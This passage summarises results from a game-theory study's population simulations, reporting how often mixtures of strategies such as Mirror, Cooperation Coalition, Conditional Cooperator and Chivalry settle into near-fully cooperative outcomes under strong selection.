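The study also simulated populations in which successful strategies become more common. Under strong selection, about 80 percent of 2,000 random starting mixtures ended with Mirror, Cooperation Coalition and Conditional Cooperator at one third each. In the rest, Chivalry survived and Cooperation Coalition nearly died out. Both outcomes are almost fully cooperative, but unconditional sharers survive only in the second. Conditional Cooperator is weakly dominated in the pool of nine, yet it makes up a third of the population in the more common outcome because the opponents it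 does worse against have almost disappeared.
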